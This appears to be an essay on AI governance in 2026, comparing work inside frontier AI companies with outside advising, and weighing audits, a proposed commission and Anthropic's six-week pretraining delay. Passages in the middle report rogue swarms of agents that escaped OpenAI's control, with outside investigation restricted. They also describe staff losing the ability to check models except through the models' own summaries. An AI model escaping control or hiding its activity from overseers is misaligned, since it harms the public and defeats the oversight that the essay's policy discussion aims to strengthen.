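Baird relies on two precedents. One is a commission on the intelligence agencies after the Cold War, which recommended in 1996 that they turn towards threats such as terrorism. That was good advice, but the agencies still failed to prevent the attacks of September 2001. The other is the commission on those attacks, whose report led to a major law within five months. However, the report took 20 months to write, and Congress was under pressure to act on it after almost 3,000 deaths and a determined campaign by victims' families. An AI commission might have no comparable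 pressure behind its recommendations.

Delay is the most obvious objection. If the new Congress created the commission in January 2027, the first report would arrive in July at the earliest. If Congress then passed a law by the end of the year with the same 18-month delay as SAFE AI, most of the rules would take effect in mid-2029. Meanwhile, members who didn't want to vote on AI could say they were waiting for the commission.

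Congress may already have enough proposals. The House task force gave it dozens of recommendations in December 2024, and members now have three detailed bills before them. If the real obstacles are the Senate's 60-vote threshold and the president's opposition, another report won't remove them. Developers on the commission could also weaken its advice, or at least raise suspicion that they had. Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, chaired an earlier congressional commission on AI and national security.

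Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has instead suggested a select committee on AI to his party's leaders. Its members would all be legislators, and the House could give it the power to subpoena witnesses, making it harder for Altman to decline an invitation. It would have less technical expertise than Baird's commission and would still have to get that expertise from outside.

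## Working outside or inside the companies

Many of the people with the technical knowledge that a commission on AI would need work for the companies it would study. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued in public about whether they should work there. On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) told the researchers he had trained that it was time to leave if they put safety first. Others have given reasons for staying. Both arguments depend on a few claims about how companies and governments behave, and a reader can accept some of these claims and reject others.

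### Who left, and who stayed

Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved. He thinks the companies do something similar. In January he told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good with AI, and he called this "motivated cognition", in which people avoid thoughts that threaten their self-image.

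Bengio also used his letter to recruit. He founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work, but that it lacked time and people like his readers.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing, and that he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now runs a small research non-profit, the AI Futures Project, told senators that he left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

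Only Kokotajlo went on to do the kind of work that think tanks do. METR needs the companies' permission for much of what it does, and LawZero builds AI itself. An argument for leaving a company therefore isn't always an argument for advising a government. Bengio, for example, doubts that governments will regulate AI sufficiently in time.

Evan Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He stayed when Jacob Coxon resigned, although he agreed with Coxon about the danger. In a post quoted in *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. These remarks explain his beliefs better than his decision to stay. Holden Karnofsky gave a fuller defence of working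 at Anthropic when Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. Karnofsky said he was "not exactly a neutral party", because he works there and is married to its president.

### The case for working outside

The argument for advising governments from outside has three premises:

1. Competition keeps any one company from restraining itself enough.
2. Only a law can bind all the companies.
3. Lawmakers need advice on that law from people who don't answer to the companies.

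Many insiders accept the premise about competition. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Benton thinks that every frontier company underinvests in safety because falling behind would hurt it too much. OpenAI's behaviour last summer fits this view. Fortune reported that on 28 August, less than seven weeks after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, the company started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

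The best objection is that restraint can be good for business. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Investors didn't seem to mind restraint either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced that it had delayed training its next model, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that cites Reuters. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay would cost very little.

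A company can copy a rival's inexpensive practice to win recruits, but it can't so easily match a pause that would lose it its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also points out a problem with leading by example: Anthropic races towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so encourages its rivals in both races. Amodei partly agrees, saying that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field. A company can also abandon its restraint. Anthropic has dropped a pledge to halt development if it couldn't control its models' risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which is a looser promise. So competition probably allows some restraint, but only as much as a company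 thinks its business can withstand.

Karnofsky also disputes the usual view that every company would like to slow down but is afraid to do so alone. He thinks this explains almost nothing, because many of the people building AI don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and would be delighted if Anthropic quit. Karnofsky says this to defend a safety-minded company's decision to compete. But if he is right about the rivals, the case for a law gets stronger, because a company that doesn't want to slow down won't follow a good example or join a pact.

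He thinks government has to play an important part in getting the risk to a low level, but he disagrees about where to start. At Open Philanthropy, he saw farm animal campaigners get quick results by asking grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use cage-free eggs, whereas passing a new law meant fighting over every line. He estimates adherence to the pledges at around 50%, maybe more.

Getting half of hens out of cages is a good result, because each hen that leaves is better off whatever happens on other farms. But if only half of the AI industry is careful, that half could still suffer from an accident in the other. Karnofsky's partial answer is that several responsible companies could use their own AI systems to detect and counter rogue ones. That might work if they had most of the computing power and the best models, but nobody can guarantee that they will.

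Benton says that companies that agreed by contract to hold back together would currently risk antitrust liability, because competition law restricts deals between rivals. He thinks they need "legal cover", which only government can give.

A harder objection is that an American law doesn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China (Lifland 2026, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). This is a good reason to doubt that a domestic law is enough, but not to prefer working in a company, since only governments can make such an agreement.

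Bengio's worry about time is more damaging. At a 2026 summit in Copenhagen, he said that even well-meaning company leaders had to race to survive, and that the only solution was for democracies to set rules for every company (CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*). By October, he didn't expect enough of those rules in time. If he is right on both points, the outside route is necessary but likely to fail. That may be why he sends people to LawZero rather than to Congress.

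The premise about advice looks weaker than it did a few years ago, because company leaders now ask for fairly strict rules themselves. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says the government should be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei asks for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Mowshowitz quotes him opposing most preemption of state laws and rejecting the idea that complying with AI rules should shield a company from liability for harm.

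A lawmaker would still need to hear from others, mainly about the details. Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Lifland thinks the idea is promising but the wait is too short, and he would also cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. He may be wrong about the cap, but a senator who had heard only from Amodei wouldn't know that well-informed people consider Amodei's proposal too mild. Few of Amodei's employees are likely to testify against it.

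### The case for working inside

The argument for working in a company also has three premises:

1. The decisions that matter are taken within weeks.
2. The facts needed to make them well are inside the companies.
3. One careful employee can change a decision.

Kokotajlo, who left one of the companies, told senators in September that he saw about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Amodei complained in June of a "slow and rickety policy apparatus", and most of the SAFE AI Act couldn't take effect before July 2028 even if Congress passed it in January. By Kokotajlo's estimate, a strong law has a good chance of arriving too late, and until it arrives the companies' staff will make most of the choices.

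However, speed helps only those who have a say in a company's decisions. Bengio argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with their main goal, which he says is to make the next model easier to ship. Managers can also reverse a quick decision just as quickly. But some quick decisions have lasting effects. An engineer who persuades a company to secure its servers before training a dangerous model can prevent a theft that no later law could undo.

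Almost everyone accepts that people inside the companies have the best access to the facts. Bengio concedes that staff have "vastly more information and resources than the public does", and calls this a real reason to stay. Karnofsky lists three ways a frontier company can reduce risk: making safety measures cheap enough for rivals to adopt, using a reputation for responsibility to recruit, and informing the world. A company with powerful and popular models can see how people use them and how the models misbehave.

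But lawmakers can't use information that a company keeps to itself. Kokotajlo told the senators that there had been several rogue swarms of agents and that METR had been allowed to investigate only one. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death, but not being allowed to ask about the other dinosaurs that got out. Some OpenAI employees presumably knew about the other swarms. They could argue internally for disclosure, and perhaps some did, but the decision was OpenAI's.

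The insiders' advantage may also be shrinking. Kokotajlo quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore and struggles to engage deeply with the AI models' explanations of their work. An employee who knows a system mainly through the system's own summaries is in a weaker position than an engineer was a few years ago. Outside investigators have the same trouble, as METR found when it used AI agents to read transcripts, so the gap narrows without outsiders understanding the systems any better.

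Mrinank Sharma's career is evidence both for and against the power of one employee. He led Anthropic's safeguards research team until February 2026. In his farewell letter he said he had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and put them into production, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*. Few congressional witnesses can claim such a concrete contribution. But Sharma resigned, and Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that he wrote of the team constantly facing pressure "to set aside what matters most".

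His list doesn't show how much difference he made, because another team leader might have built the same defences. Suppose Anna, a safety researcher, can persuade her company to postpone 30 out of 100 risky releases. If her replacement would get 25 postponed, Anna adds only five by staying. If her replacement would never object, she adds all 30. Benton says many safety researchers he knows fear something like the second case, with less conscientious people taking their place if they stop. They also fear that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue.

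The more researchers heed Bengio's appeal, the worse this problem gets. A company can replace one careful researcher with another, but if hundreds leave together, it may have to hire people who worry less about the dangers. Karnofsky expects that if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from the companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off. He seems to underestimate the slowdown, since that group includes the founders of one of the leading developers, though investors would probably have backed somebody else.

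Bengio quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. The people who left have a good reply to this. Each of these colleagues may be right that the race would go on without them, but it depends on thousands of people, many of whom reason the same way, and it would be hard to run if they all left.

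Leaving can also give a researcher a public audience that staying can't. Coxon's post about resigning from Anthropic had more than 115 million views within a day, according to Axios. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged in the days that followed, though they add that company chiefs' calls for a slowdown fuelled it further. But a researcher can resign in protest only once, and such resignations will get less attention as they become more common.

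Karnofsky doesn't think that everyone who cares about safety should join a company. He says a non-profit's models are less impressive, but it can offer neutrality, which he could not have offered anywhere because of his marriage. Comparing the two routes by their strengths seems right. A researcher who knows how to secure a particular company's servers would waste much of that knowledge at a think tank. But someone who owns no shares and can explain to a committee what a safety test measures is probably more useful outside the companies, where such people are scarcer.

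### Three ways to get an outside audit

Both routes have lately produced progress towards the same goal of having outsiders check what frontier developers do. Sam Altman asked Congress for independent audits in May 2023, but Congress has not required them. In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring them, six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors, and Anthropic gave METR access by agreement.

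| | Illinois law | Promise to the White House | Anthropic's agreement with METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Signed in July 2026; yearly audits start in 2028 | Accord signed in September 2026; companies are to hire auditors by 31 December | Amodei proposed such access in September 2026; METR had it in October |
| Coverage | Large frontier developers | The six companies that agreed | One company |
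| Enforceability | A company that refuses breaks the law | No legal penalty for breaking the promise | No statute requires the arrangement |
| Depth of access | Unknown until the first audits | Unknown until the auditors start work | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Ease of reversal | Hard: Illinois would have to repeal it, a court strike it down or Congress preempt it | Easy: a company can stop cooperating, and a president can stop asking | Easy: Anthropic can end it |

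The voluntary routes are much faster. Anthropic had evaluators in its offices about a month after a public proposal, while the first audit under the Illinois law will come more than four and a half years after Altman's request. If a company builds a dangerous model in 2027, the law will not yet require an audit.

The voluntary routes do worst on coverage, and counting companies understates the problem. The developers with the least to hide will volunteer first, so audits by consent reach the most reckless company last, if at all. Companies that choose their own auditors may also choose lenient ones. The promise to the White House does better than Anthropic's agreement because it includes direct competitors, and a company that broke it would at least have to explain why the others had not.

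Legally required audits also have drawbacks. METR can follow unexpected leads inside Anthropic, but a statutory auditor can insist only on what the law specifies, and companies have good reason to contest its wording. Illinois could end up with audits that cover every large developer but are less thorough than what Anthropic has already accepted. An audit requirement may also never become law. California's legislators removed yearly audits from SB 53 before passing it.

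A voluntary arrangement can make a good law easier to pass. If a company tells a committee that outsiders in its offices would paralyse its research, members can now ask how Anthropic manages. Amodei wants Congress to require all frontier companies to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Such a law would combine the depth of access in Anthropic's agreement with the coverage of the Illinois statute.

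Writing a law this way is risky because a company naturally prefers rules it already follows. For example, Anthropic's terms let it make certain redactions, and legislators who copied those terms would give the same power to companies with worse motives. Someone who doesn't work for Anthropic has to read the terms and say which parts to leave out. Former employees are well suited to this and to the audits, and a law that covers every large developer will require many more auditors who know what to look for.

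### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

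A company can impose a delay without a hearing, a vote or a lawsuit. None of the three bills before Congress could have produced one in November, and a think tank could only have recommended it.

The delay will slow the arrival of dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model and considers it slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run but didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods and use them in January, so the next model should make up most of the lost time.

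Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research into making future models more capable. Lifland estimates larger effects for this kind of rule.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late, once | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks for automated AI research, and 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
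| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months, and 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait after each model does more than a single, longer postponement because it recurs and directly slows the research. The estimates assume that companies keep to the wait the whole time AI is speeding up its own development, and Lifland calls some of his assumptions generous. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't independent support. If the model is wrong about how much AI systems speed up research, both sets of figures are wrong.

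Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures comes close to adding that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

That is a fair criticism of the delay as a way to slow AI down, but that wasn't its main purpose. If thieves could have copied the model in November and can't in January, the delay might prevent a disaster even though the next model is nearly as capable as it would have been without it. The AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't measure this benefit, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the delay improved security. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.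 He could be right about the commercial cost even if Lifland is right about capabilities, because a product released six weeks late loses sales whether or not research has slowed.

Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the delay was real. Under StanislavKrym's post, one reader asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, someone would blow the whistle. METR's team at Anthropic may be able to check, as long as Anthropic lets it stay. Kokotajlo offered senators a more general test. If the companies really slow down, the slowdown will be visible in their progress towards automating AI research, but most of the data on that progress currently belongs to the companies.
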